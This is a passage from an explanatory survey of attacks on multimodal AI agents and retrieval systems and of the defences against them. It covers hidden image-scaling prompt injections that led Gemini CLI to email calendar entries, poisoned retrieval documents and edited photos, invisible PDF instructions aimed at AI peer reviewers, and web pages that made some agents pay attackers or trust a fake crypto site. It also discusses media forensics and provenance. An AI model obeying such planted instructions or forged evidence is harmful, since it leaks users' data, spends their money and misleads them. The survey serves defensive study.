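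### When shrinking an image creates the flaw

Resampling, meant as a defense, can also enable attacks. To save computing, many products shrink large pictures before giving them to a model. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits showed that this step could reveal a planted instruction that was invisible in the original (*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, 2025).

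Shrinking an image replaces each group of pixels with a single one. If the image has very fine detail, the result can contain patterns that a person would not see in the original. For example, alternating black and white stripes one pixel wide look grey from a normal distance, but software that keeps only every second pixel will turn them solid black or solid white, depending on where it starts. Products mostly use more careful methods that mix neighbouring pixels, but these also follow fixed rules, which an attacker can work out and exploit.

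Trail of Bits demonstrated the flaw in six systems: Google's Gemini CLI (a tool for using Gemini by typing commands), the Gemini website, Gemini's programming interface, Google's Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and an agent called Genspark. In the Gemini CLI case, a user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, and the model sent entries from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address through Zapier, a service that connects apps. Zapier's default setup let the model use its tools without asking the user. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture, so even a careful user would not have seen the version the model received. The demonstrations didn't include success rates, so they don't show how reliable the attack was.

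*Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, presented at the security conference Black Hat Europe in 2025, extended the work to audio conversion and other preparatory steps.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, tested a related attack on four commercial models. They counted the attack as a success when a model could read the hidden text only after the image was shrunk. It succeeded in 58.75% of cases with extreme shrinking, but in only 5.6% with the mildest shrinking tested. Reading the text rarely led to obeying it, since web agents did what the attacker wanted only about 4% of the time. The danger is therefore greatest in systems that shrink images heavily and let the model act without approval.

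Their defence, ScaleGuard, checks whether a picture's content stays consistent at different sizes, which is much the same idea as WaveGuard used for sound. ScaleGuard reduced the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. When attackers had one round to adapt to it, the rate fell from 42.5% to 15.0%. The starting rate was lower in that case because pictures made to evade ScaleGuard were weaker attacks to begin with. ScaleGuard raised no false alarms on the harmless test pictures. General-purpose changes to the image gave little protection.

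As a simpler fix, Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. A developer who can't avoid changing an image should show the user the version that the model will receive. This preview would have exposed the hidden text in the Gemini CLI case, but few people would inspect every image that an agent collects during a long task. The company therefore considers the strongest defence to be preventing text in an image from starting a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation.

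## Fabricated documents and edited pictures in retrieval

Requiring the user's approval can stop a picture from triggering a payment. It doesn't help a user who asks a question and gets a confident answer based on a forged report, because the agent has done what the user asked and there is no suspicious action to refuse. An attacker may only need to publish such a report where the system will find it.

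### Retrieved, then believed

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, gave the first systematic account of this attack for text. They identified two conditions that a planted item has to meet. Under the *retrieval condition*, the system has to select the item for the question the attacker has in mind. Under the *generation condition*, the model has to give the attacker's answer after reading it. Overall success is therefore a product:

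attack success rate = (system retrieves the item) × (model gives the attacker's answer, having received it)

An item can easily meet one condition and fail the other. A page that only repeated the question would score very high for similarity but would not change the answer, while a persuasive forgery on another subject would not be retrieved, so it would never reach the model.

Models are vulnerable to the second step because retrieval is meant to override what they learned in training. Developers want a model to answer from this morning's price list, even if it was trained on last year's. A model that always relied on its training would be hard to fool this way, but useless for questions about recent news.

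In their best-known test, Zou and colleagues added five texts for each target question to a collection of nearly 2.7 million. The system then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of those questions, while five earlier methods stayed below 70%. In this black-box attack, the attacker could not read the collection or query the retriever or the language model. The attacker only had to get texts into the collection, for instance by editing Wikipedia, putting up a website or working for the company that owned the files. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are long out of date, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

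The language model receives only the few passages that the retriever selects, so five planted texts can make up a large share of its input even when the collection holds 2.7 million. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) criticizes PoisonedRAG for working only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. The attacker also has to choose the questions in advance. At five texts each, a thousand questions would take five thousand texts, which someone might notice.

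Zou and colleagues tried several defences, including rewording the question and flagging text to which a language model assigns low probability, but none was sufficient. One general reason, according to *RAGSentinel* (2026), is that planted documents can be fluent, relevant and plausible. If a defence examines only the wording, the attacker can rewrite the document to try to evade it.

### One computed image among a thousand pages

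Some systems search pictures of document pages instead of extracted text, to keep the charts and tables. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, attacked such systems by adding one altered page image to a collection of 1,000. In most versions of the attack, the alteration was an adversarial perturbation designed both to get the page retrieved and to influence the answer the model generated from it.

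Success depended heavily on the attacker's access. The table covers attacks on a single question. Its last column gives the similarity between the model's answer and the attacker's when the researchers showed the model only the planted page, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What the attacker had | Planted page ranked first | Similarity to the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the retriever and the language model | 40% to 100% | 0.55 to 1.00 |
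| Weights of several candidates, including the right ones | 0% to 100% | 0.47 to 0.81 |
| Weights of other models only | 0% | about 0.46 |
| No weights, only a commercial image generator | 20% to 100% | 0.40 to about 0.9 |

The attack in the third row did not transfer at all, as with the wallpaper patches and image jailbreaks described earlier. Its similarity of 0.46 is about what an attack with no effect would score, because a true and a false answer to the same question share many words.

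In the last row, pages from one image generator often ranked first, but their scores for changing the answer were no higher than those of failed attacks. Pages from the other generator changed the answer more but ranked first less often. Shereen and colleagues attribute the partial success of these pages to readable text in the images. Each ranking figure comes from only five runs, so 40% means two successes.

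They also tried to make a single image that would spoil the answer to every question. With CLIP, an older and widely used retrieval model, the system ranked the image first for at least 90% of test questions. With two newer retrieval models, the image never ranked first, and all the black-box versions of the attack failed. It is much harder to make an image that resembles every question than one that resembles a single question.

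As a defence, Shereen and colleagues asked a second vision-language model whether the retrieved page was relevant and whether the answer followed from it. Two of the three models they tried as judges caught nearly all of the attacks, giving them scores near zero. Attackers who had a judge's weights could fool that judge, but the same images did not fool the others. The researchers conclude that a judge does not make the system robust. Their results also support the milder conclusion that a judge can stop this particular attack if the attacker lacks its weights. A judge would be less useful against a relevant page that contains a lie, since an answer can follow from a false document.

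### Vis-Poison

*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) attacks retrieval with pictures edited to show false facts. Suppose a user asks how many toes a rooster has. The attacker publishes an ordinary-looking photograph of a rooster with the wrong number of toes, and the model counts them. The attack uses no hidden command or false caption, and the attacker needs no access to any part of the system. One edited picture per question is enough if the system collects it.

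The team tested 1,260 such pictures in collections of up to 30,000 photographs. Some of the systems captioned every photograph and searched the captions, while others compared the question with the photographs directly. Both designs passed only the top-ranked picture to the language model.

In the largest collections, the attack succeeded from start to finish in 40.16% to 65.40% of cases, depending on the models and the collection. Most of this variation comes from how often the system retrieved the planted picture and how often the model gave the attacker's answer when it received the picture. With the weakest captioning model, for example, the system retrieved 57.2% of the planted pictures from one collection, and GPT-5.4 gave the attacker's answer for 70.1% of all the planted pictures when it received them. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.1%, close to the measured success rate of 40.95%.

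With captions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the retrieval rate on the same collection fell from 92.8% among 1,000 photographs to 79.8% among 30,000, and the open web is far larger. Both collections were also general sets of everyday photographs, so they probably held few other pictures of the same subject as a planted one, whereas a real search for roosters would find thousands of genuine pictures. The end-to-end figures may therefore be too high for web search, though they could be realistic for a small company archive with one picture of each product.

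The more worrying result concerns questions the models could already answer correctly. Liang and colleagues asked each question first without a picture, then with a genuine one, and finally with the edited one.

| Model | Correct from memory | Correct with genuine picture | Attacker's answer with edited picture | Known facts overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.1% | 86.0% | 69.5% | 60.7% |
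| GPT-5.4 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 70.1% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.9% | 87.1% | 69.6% | 61.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.3% | 75.6% | 68.7% | 59.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45.0% | 86.1% | 73.1% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 54.0% | 82.9% | 68.1% | 62.4% |

The last column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly from memory. An edited picture still changed the answer to the attacker's about six times in ten, so knowing the fact gave only a little protection.

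Genuine pictures raised the average accuracy from 49.3% to 83.6%, so the models' reliance on pictures was generally justified, not simply gullible. A model can't distinguish its correct memories from its incorrect ones, and one that dismissed every picture that contradicted its memory would lose much of that gain.

The figures favour the attacker in one respect, because Liang and colleagues counted only pictures that a checking model had already accepted as clear support for the wrong answer, and they used the same model to judge the results. A real attacker could discard weak pictures in the same way, but the rates don't apply to edits chosen at random.

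### Why a filter for commands misses a false picture

Liang and colleagues ran three defences on samples of 180 pictures. The first was TruFor, a forgery detector from 2023 that looks for traces of editing. At its standard threshold of 0.5, it blocked seven pictures (3.89%). The average score was 0.11, so most of the pictures were well below the threshold. The team did not report how many genuine photographs a lower threshold would have flagged. They also tested only one such detector, which is old by the standards of image editing.

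The second defence used a model to describe each picture in words. Other software then searched the description for attempts to manipulate a model and compared its claims with information on the web. This blocked 22.78% of the pictures. It missed the rest mainly because a general description of a rooster seldom mentions its toes, and the question that directs the model's attention to the feet comes only after the check.

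The same text check blocked every sample of an older attack, PoisonedEye, which puts instructions in the text attached to a picture. It also often stopped attacks that stated a falsehood in writing. A filter can recognise a planted instruction because a command addressed to a machine looks out of place in a photo caption. False evidence doesn't stand out in this way, so detecting it requires checking whether it is true.

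For the third defence, the team gave the model three retrieved pictures instead of one. The attacker's success rate in changing the answer fell only from 70.6% to 63.1%, even though only one of the three pictures was the attacker's.

### Text that only the machine reads

A document can combine false evidence with planted instructions, and it can hide either one from human readers. For example, a PDF can contain text that software extracts but that doesn't appear on the printed page. People also use this feature legitimately to make documents searchable or accessible.

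*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a small test with a school algebra quiz. The printed quiz had five problems and an optional challenge. One copy also had invisible text with a sixth problem and several requests addressed to AI systems. Claude and OpenAI's Codex each prepared an answer sheet. Both ignored the requests, such as one to identify themselves, but included a solution to the sixth problem and noted that it was not on the visible page.

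The test ran each assistant once on each version, so it gives no failure rate. It does suggest a gap in the defences, because both assistants treated the obvious commands as mere text but accepted an ordinary-looking item that added to their work. Here the item was a harmless sixth algebra problem, but an extra line in a list of invoices to pay would do harm.

Academic authors have tried the same trick on reviewers who use AI. A July 2025 audit, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found concealed instructions in 18 preprints, most of them asking for a favourable review. The simplest instructions may not have worked well. *Publish to Perish* (2025) reports a test in which the model ignored a hidden request to leave out weaknesses. Its review was positive, but it had also reviewed the same paper positively without the hidden text.

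In other controlled studies, hidden instructions did raise scores, according to the review *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026). The review also describes two ways to influence an AI reviewer without hidden text, so removing such text would not prevent them. In one study, rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised their scores by 0.45 points on average. In another, AI reviewers favourably assessed machine-written papers whose experiments had never taken place.

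### What people have found outside laboratories

In early 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. It put Germain first and cited an invented contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's AI search answers were repeating the ranking as fact, Germain says in the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Google and OpenAI said they already knew about the problem and were working on it.

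Both conditions were easy to meet because nobody else had ranked journalists by hot-dog eating, so the page had no competition and the models had no information that contradicted it. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival ranking, the AI answer still named Germain. Germain says this was because other pages had by then repeated the first claim, including the BBC article that exposed it as false.

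Germain also found commercial cases, in which AI answers drew on a company's fake study of its own medical product and on sponsored financial advice.

Other pages contain instructions meant for agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes two campaigns found on live websites. In the first, a page disguised as software documentation instructed agents to pay $3 for a licence key. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit and tested it in isolation with 26 language models. The agent paid when running on four of them, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

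No victim appears in the report. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page asked for, so Zscaler suspects the money came from earlier attacks. The page also offered the same payment options to human visitors.

The second campaign used a copy of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text instructing models to treat the copy as the official site. GPT-5.4 accepted the copy when given it among other pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given it alone. When Zscaler also supplied the real site, none of the 26 models accepted the copy.

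Criminals have also hidden instructions in advertisements and emails. *Fooling AI Agents*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, describes a scam advertisement, found in December 2025, whose page contained hidden text urging AI advertising checkers to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working checker. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda, an email security company, found an invoice email containing a hidden instruction for the AI that summarised the inbox to add an urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the phishing campaign was.

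All three companies sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to stress the danger. Two large searches of the web help show how common the attacks are. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and added results from two other search services. It confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions. The paper calls the practice widespread, but in Common Crawl it affected 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million.

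Site owners had placed nearly four-fifths of these instructions on their own sites. Many told AI crawlers to produce nonsense, leave personal data alone or reveal that they were machines. About 1,500 were meant to improve somebody's reputation, for instance by demanding good reviews, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structural markings.

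Google ran a similar search and reported in April 2026 that most attempts were crude and many looked like pranks or experiments. The number of malicious attempts grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects attempts to grow in scale and sophistication because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to automate their work.

All these incidents relied on text or ordinary false claims. None of the reports describes a criminal using an adversarial perturbation in sound or pixels against an agent. This is weak evidence that no criminal has done so, because both web searches matched known phrases in text and could not have found an altered picture or recording. They would also have missed Germain's page, which contained a lie but no instruction. Attackers may have little reason to use anything more elaborate for now, because writing a web page is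 easier than computing a perturbation and does not require a model's weights.

### Vetting the sources

The most obvious defence is to control what enters the collection. A company can limit its agent to approved documents, record who added each one and require a second person to check changes. Signed provenance records can support these checks. In Zscaler's second test, one known genuine source was enough to stop all 26 models from trusting the fake site, which gives some idea of how much this control can help.

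Vetting requires somebody to maintain a list of approved sites, and an agent that reads only those sites can't answer questions about the rest of the web. Approved sources can also be tampered with. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

Barracuda recommends removing invisible text before a document reaches the model. Software can also compare the text it extracts from a file with the text on the rendered page and warn the user if they differ. This comparison would have revealed the sixth problem in Howard's quiz. These checks are easy to run, but they don't catch false information that is visible on the page.

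### Comparing documents with each other

A system can also retrieve more documents and look for signs that somebody planted some of them. *GuardRAG* (2026) does this by removing duplicates, grouping the remaining documents by meaning and discarding groups that look coordinated. It made poisoning succeed less often in tests with six language models on three question sets. It stays fast because it needs no extra calls to a language model.

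The method depends on planted documents resembling one another. If the system retrieves only one or two of them, there may be no pattern to find, so the method is poorly suited to attacks such as Vis-Poison that need only a single item. It can also discard accurate documents because they resemble one another, as ten correct reports of the same election result would.

Agreement among documents is thus ambiguous evidence, because it might come from ten witnesses or from one person with ten websites. Its value depends on whether the documents are independent, which their content alone may not show. The hot dog ranking gained support from pages that had all taken the claim from Germain, including one that denied it.

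Adding documents to the model's input is a weaker defence. It barely reduced Vis-Poison's success. In Shereen and colleagues' tests, retrieving five pages instead of one largely defeated images prepared for a system that retrieved one. Attackers who prepared for five pages regained much of their success against CLIP, though not against the two newer retrieval models. These attackers had the models' weights and a tenth of the document collection, which outsiders would rarely have.

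### Answering from each source separately

When a model reads all the passages together, one planted passage can influence how it interprets the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevent this by keeping the passages apart. Their system, RobustRAG, has two versions. The simpler one works as follows:

1. It divides the retrieved passages into small groups.
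2. The language model answers the question once for each group, without seeing the others.
3. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one.
4. The model writes a final answer from the most frequent keywords, without seeing the passages again.

Suppose the system retrieves ten passages about the world's highest mountain, divides them into five pairs, and generates an answer from each pair. If one passage falsely names Mount Fuji, it can affect only one of the five answers, however persuasive it is. "Everest" may then appear in four answers and "Fuji" in one. Repeating "Fuji" a hundred times in that passage wouldn't help the attacker, because the system counts a keyword only once per answer.

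The other version combines the groups' predictions for each next word. Every probability lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much a single group can shift the total.

RobustRAG reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to about 10%, both for false passages like those in PoisonedRAG and for planted instructions. It works on both because it limits the influence of any one passage without detecting what is wrong with it.

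Xiang and colleagues tested their system on a set of questions about recent news. It answered 71% correctly when nobody attacked it, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, they also proved that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in one of the ten passages, even if the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked. None of the screen defences described earlier has such a guarantee, and several failed once attackers adapted.

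The guarantee depends on the number of malicious passages, which the defender doesn't control. The main tests allowed one malicious passage in ten, whereas PoisonedRAG added five texts per question. Xiang and colleagues accept that no method based on the passages alone can work unless the useful honest ones outnumber the malicious ones. Grouping passages can make this requirement stricter. If ten passages are grouped into pairs, three malicious ones in different pairs could spoil three of the five answers, even though the other seven passages are honest.

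The defence also needs more computing. With five groups, the simpler version calls the model six times instead of once, although each call is short and the first five can run at the same time. Accuracy may also fall on questions that require facts from several passages, because no single group may contain them all. Shereen and colleagues say that defences of this kind significantly reduce accuracy when there is no attack, and that most are hard to apply to images. Xiang and colleagues found no such loss on their own news questions, so the loss probably depends on the task.

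*ShieldRAG* (November 2026) describes a system that uses the model's own knowledge as an additional source, by having the model write down what it already knows and combining this with the retrieved evidence. On questions that require several facts, with five poisoned documents per question, the system answered only 57.0% correctly, though this was better than the 39.0% for an earlier defence, Astute RAG. Leaving out the written-down knowledge made the results worse in every repetition.

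Liang and colleagues' results suggest why consulting the model's memory separately may help. Their models often had the right answer from memory but dropped it when shown the edited picture. A system that recorded the first answer could at least detect the conflict and look for more evidence. This would not help with recent events or a company's internal affairs, which the model has no memory of.

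An agent doesn't always have a second source to check an image against. A search engine can find other photographs of roosters, but an agent that handles refunds may have only one photograph of a smashed parcel, taken by the customer who wants the refund.

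## What media forensics can tell an agent

An agent that handles refunds may have nothing to compare a customer's photograph with, but it can still examine the file. Some forensic software looks for signs that AI generated the file, and some looks for edited parts. Watermarks and signed provenance records work differently, because the software or camera that makes the file has to add them.

### Detectors of generated media

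Image generators leave traces that people rarely see. Many generators produce a small picture and then enlarge it, computing neighbouring pixels from the same few numbers. This makes the relationships between neighbouring pixels more regular than in a photograph. A detector called NPR checks for this regularity by subtracting one pixel in each small block from the others, which removes most of the scene and leaves the local pattern. A classifier trained on real and generated images then turns the pattern into a score. Other detectors check for unusual frequencies, or classify the vector that a large pretrained vision model produces from the image.

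A general-purpose vision-language model can also judge whether a picture is real, and can use general knowledge to do so. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire. Kimi-K3 judged it fake, partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the wildfire. GPT-5.6 judged it real because the lighting and terrain looked right.

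### Detectors that locate edits

No two pixels on a camera's sensor respond to light in exactly the same way. In a simple model:

recorded value = light × (1 + k) + noise

Here *k* is a small number that stays fixed for each pixel of the sensor. Software can estimate *k* from other photographs taken with the same camera, then check whether the pattern runs through the whole picture. An object pasted in from elsewhere will not match it. An agent rarely has other photographs from a customer's camera, but newer detectors can work without them, using a neural network trained to spot inconsistent noise. Compression gives another clue, because a pasted region may have lost different detail when it was saved earlier.

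These methods compare one region with the rest of the picture. Many AI editors redraw the whole picture even when the user wants to change one object, which may leave no untouched region for comparison. That could be one reason the edit detector TruFor blocked fewer than 4% of the pictures in Liang and colleagues' retrieval attack.

### Watermarks

A generator's watermark is a pattern too faint for people to notice, which a matching decoder can find later. Google's SynthID is a well-known example. It uses neural networks, but a simpler scheme shows why a decoder can reliably find something that nobody can see. Suppose the generator adds a secret pattern *p* of +1s and −1s to the brightness of the *N* pixels. The decoder takes each pixel's brightness *x*, measured from the picture's average, and computes:

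score = (1/N) Σ pᵢ · xᵢ

The picture contributes positive and negative terms that nearly cancel, while the watermark contributes +1 at every pixel. If brightness typically varies by 50 levels, the picture's share of the score is around 50/√N for N pixels. That is 0.05 for a million pixels, so a watermark with a score of 1 stands out clearly. For a crop of 10,000 pixels it is 0.5, which makes detection less reliable.

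Watermarks for text work by influencing the model's choice of words. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn that paraphrasing can defeat these watermarks and that short passages are hard to check. They also cite researchers who removed watermarks from images and audio almost perfectly, with little loss of quality. An attacker can also add a watermark to a genuine file so that it looks synthetic.

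An intact watermark shows only that a particular generator made or altered the file. If a decoder finds nothing, the file may be genuine, or it may come from a generator that uses a different mark or none.

### Signed provenance records

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. It works as follows:

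1. The camera or editing program computes a hash of the file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the protected content.
2. It puts the hash into a manifest, along with claims about the file, such as when and how somebody made it, what edits it went through and whether AI was involved.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key.
4. A checking program later recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the manifest, and uses a matching public key to check the signature. A certificate links that key to a company or device.

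The manifest is normally attached to the file. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Young and colleagues therefore recommend adding a watermark that carries an identification number. If the manifest is lost, a checking program can read the number and look up a stored copy of the manifest.

### Accuracy outside the laboratory

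Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's own detectors are about 95% accurate when the generator is known and nobody has altered the image to fool them. An agent can't safely assume either condition when a stranger sends it a picture.

Yu and colleagues tested detectors on 600 generated or edited images that had circulated online, many of them as supposed evidence of real events, and on 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The table gives the average score for each type of detector and the score of the best single detector. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine photographs accepted, so guessing scores 50%.

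| Detector | Fakes caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten visual detectors | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Six language models trained for forensics | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| Eight general-purpose models | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |

All ten visual detectors did worse on the new collection than on earlier benchmarks. PE-518, for example, averaged 95.0% balanced accuracy on eight earlier collections but 60.6% on the new one. The new collection combines unfamiliar generators, small edits, and damage from sharing and screenshots, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of these. Using several detectors would not fully solve the problem, because 37% of the fakes went undetected by at least three-quarters of the 24 detectors.

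The general-purpose models may have had an advantage, since they could have seen some of the images, or news about them, during training. The collection also contains only fakes that somebody had exposed or disclosed, so it can't show how well detectors would do on undiscovered forgeries.

Compression can also make detectors less reliable. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) reports that saving images in the common WebP format raised a detector's scores for real images by about one standard deviation and hardly changed its scores for generated ones. A correction based on real images reversed most of that increase, but it lowered the scores of generated images by a similar amount, so shifting every score equally doesn't fix the problem.

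Some benchmarks hide this weakness. In GenImage, a standard test set, real and generated images differ in file format. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that one detector appeared to improve when the images were heavily compressed, which makes little sense. When the test put all images through the same compression first, most of this improvement disappeared or turned out to have other causes. A related detector's AUC fell from 0.835 to 0.775 as compression increased in that test.

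### Photographs, documents, screenshots and recordings

How much these tools can help depends on what the agent receives.

| Input | Generated-media detector | Edit detector | Watermark | Signed record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph offered as evidence | Can catch a wholly generated picture | Suited to the task, but often misses AI edits | Identifies some generators | Can link the picture to a camera |
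| Scanned document | Very uneven on receipts and tables | Scanning disturbs the traces | Hard to add to black-and-white pages | Lost in printing and scanning |
| Agent's own screenshot | Finds nothing wrong with a real page | Finds nothing wrong with a real page | May survive in a picture on the page | Lost |
| Recording | Can catch a synthetic voice | Can look for joins | Identifies some speech generators | Can reveal changes to a publisher's file |

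Detectors often miss small edits to photographs. In one case in Yu and colleagues' collection, somebody submitted a picture of a shopfront, edited to remove two parked vehicles, as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 detectors accepted the original and rejected the edit. For 17 of 20 such pairs, most of the detectors accepted both pictures. An agent that approves safety reports or insurance claims would face this kind of forgery.

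Generated documents are also hard to detect. In *TextRich*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five published detectors on about 6,000 real images full of text, such as receipts, tables and app screenshots, and about as many made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Four detectors were right only 50% to 58% of the time and missed 83% to 92% of the generated images. The fifth, NPR, caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 3% of the real ones, but it was weak on some types of document and very sensitive to JPEG compression. The team did not retrain any of the detectors for GPT-Image-2, and all the fakes came from that generator, so NPR might do better or worse on others.

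However, a forger can type an invoice with a false account number in a word processor, and it will contain no generated pixels. If the forger prints and scans it, the scan is genuine even though the invoice is false. Signed records could help with files that stay digital, since the C2PA standard covers PDFs and office documents. But the supplier would have to sign its invoices, and the agent would have to know which signature to expect.

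A detector's usefulness on a screenshot depends on who took it. If a customer sends a screenshot of a bank transfer, somebody may have forged it, and a detector can check for signs of forgery. If the agent's own software captured the screen a moment ago, the agent already knows where the image came from.

Detectors also respond to what surrounds a picture. In Yu and colleagues' collection, 126 fakes appeared inside a larger image, such as a screenshot of a social media post. With the surroundings cropped away, the visual detectors caught 5 percentage points more of these fakes on average, while the general-purpose models caught about 13 points fewer. Those models had often relied on a visible watermark or a suspicious caption. An attacker who controls the post can leave those clues out, so an agent should not count on them.

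The anti-spoofing detectors described earlier can catch some cloned voices, but they are less useful against AudioHijack, which can alter a real person's speech. A signed record could help here, because if an attacker alters a podcast after the broadcaster signs it, the signature no longer matches. But an attacker can also remove the signature, or publish and sign their own podcast.

### Synthetic and hostile are different things

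A deepfake detector has no manipulation to detect in a screenshot of a real page with planted text, because the image shows the page accurately. In RedTeamCUA, for example, the attacks arrived as ordinary posts and messages, which the browser displayed in the same fonts as other users' text. Correctly classifying the screenshot as genuine would not have protected the agent.

Fake advertisements that contain a generated picture or a hidden computed perturbation are partial exceptions. Detectors might flag the generated picture, but they would also flag a harmless advertisement made the same way. A perturbation does alter the image, but a detector trained on the traces of image generators wouldn't necessarily recognise it.

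More and more harmless content is synthetic too. Shops use generated product pictures, and people use language models to write emails. Some of this content is now deliberately marked as synthetic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, August 2026) reported that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text written by Claude. An agent that distrusted every marked email would distrust many honest people.

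The following formula shows how much a "synthetic" label should worry an agent, assuming a detector that makes no mistakes:

odds of hostile after the label = odds before × (share of hostile files that are synthetic) / (share of harmless files that are synthetic)

Suppose that 1% of pictures on web pages are hostile, and that 90% of hostile pictures and 30% of harmless ones are synthetic. A "synthetic" label then triples the odds that a picture is hostile, but only about 3% of labelled pictures are hostile. If the synthetic share of harmless pictures rises to 90%, the label is no longer evidence of hostility. These percentages are invented, but the same trend would make the label from any detector, however accurate, less useful for identifying hostile pictures.

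### When the attack is false evidence

Under the same formula, the label can also be strong evidence of fraud. An honest customer has little reason to generate a photograph of a smashed parcel. If only 1% of honest refund photographs are synthetic and the other figures stay the same, the label multiplies the odds of fraud by 90, and nearly half of the labelled photographs are fraudulent. With edited pictures, receipts and identity papers, the agent mostly needs to know whether the file is genuine.

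Real detectors give a weaker version of this result. If one refund photograph in a hundred were fake and Gemini 3.8 Flash performed as well as it did in Yu and colleagues' tests, it would flag about 60 of the 100 fakes among 10,000 photographs, along with about 155 genuine ones. Only about 28% of the flagged photographs would be fake. That is too low to refuse refunds automatically, but a company could reasonably have a person check 215 photographs instead of 10,000. The other 40 or so fakes would get through, and people who learned which edits worked would send more photographs edited that way.

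Attackers can also learn from a detector's answers. Young and colleagues recommend limiting how often outsiders can query a detector and hiding its confidence scores. A refund agent can hide the scores, but the customer still learns whether the refund went through. In Microsoft's own experiments, training a detector on images designed to fool it reduced the success of black-box attacks from 41% to 2%. That is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how well the detector would resist attacks it did not train on.

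A better detector may also lead people to check less. Young and colleagues point out that the more reliable a detector seems, the more harm its remaining misses can do, because people will trust its results. An agent that automatically pays a claim after a "genuine" result trusts the detector in the same way.

### Agents with forensic tools

Some agents can do forensic work themselves. *Code-in-the-Loop Forensics* (2025) describes ForenAgent, which examines a suspicious region and runs tools that look for unusual frequencies, sensor noise and traces of earlier compression. In one case, it correctly concluded that a picture was synthetic because the surfaces were too smooth and lacked random noise. It could make a mistake using the same clue on a phone photograph, since phones often remove noise too.

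*Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection* (2026) describes an agent that can magnify parts of an image and use 22 forensic tools. *OmniVL-Guard Pro* (2026) adds web search, so its agent can check a picture against current information. Searching could help with a photograph of a public event, but it also exposes the agent to fabricated pages.

The job of all three agents is to investigate images. A refund agent has a different job, and it would have to decide when a picture needs checking, choose a tool, interpret an uncertain score and then change what it does. No published experiment seems to have tested whether giving such an agent forensic tools reduces the harm from attacks.

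The closest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who paired detectors and flagged an image if either one classified it as fake. Adding a visual detector to a general-purpose model improved the model's balanced accuracy in only 35 of 80 pairs. The two often caught different fakes. For example, Gemini caught 45 of the 94 fakes that every visual detector missed. But the extra false alarms frequently cancelled out the gain, so adding a detector to an agent in this way could make its judgement worse.

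Another risk of using a vision-language model as the inspector is that it also reads any text in the picture, so an instruction planted there could reach both the inspector and the agent it is supposed to protect. A conventional detector such as NPR avoids this risk because it can't follow instructions.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid C2PA signature shows that neither the manifest nor the protected part of the file has changed since somebody signed the manifest with a particular key. It does not prove that the claims in the manifest are true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a manifest can be cryptographically valid even when it describes an AI-generated picture as made by a person. The signature also does not prove that the scene was real, since a camera will sign a photograph of a staged accident or a printed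 forgery.

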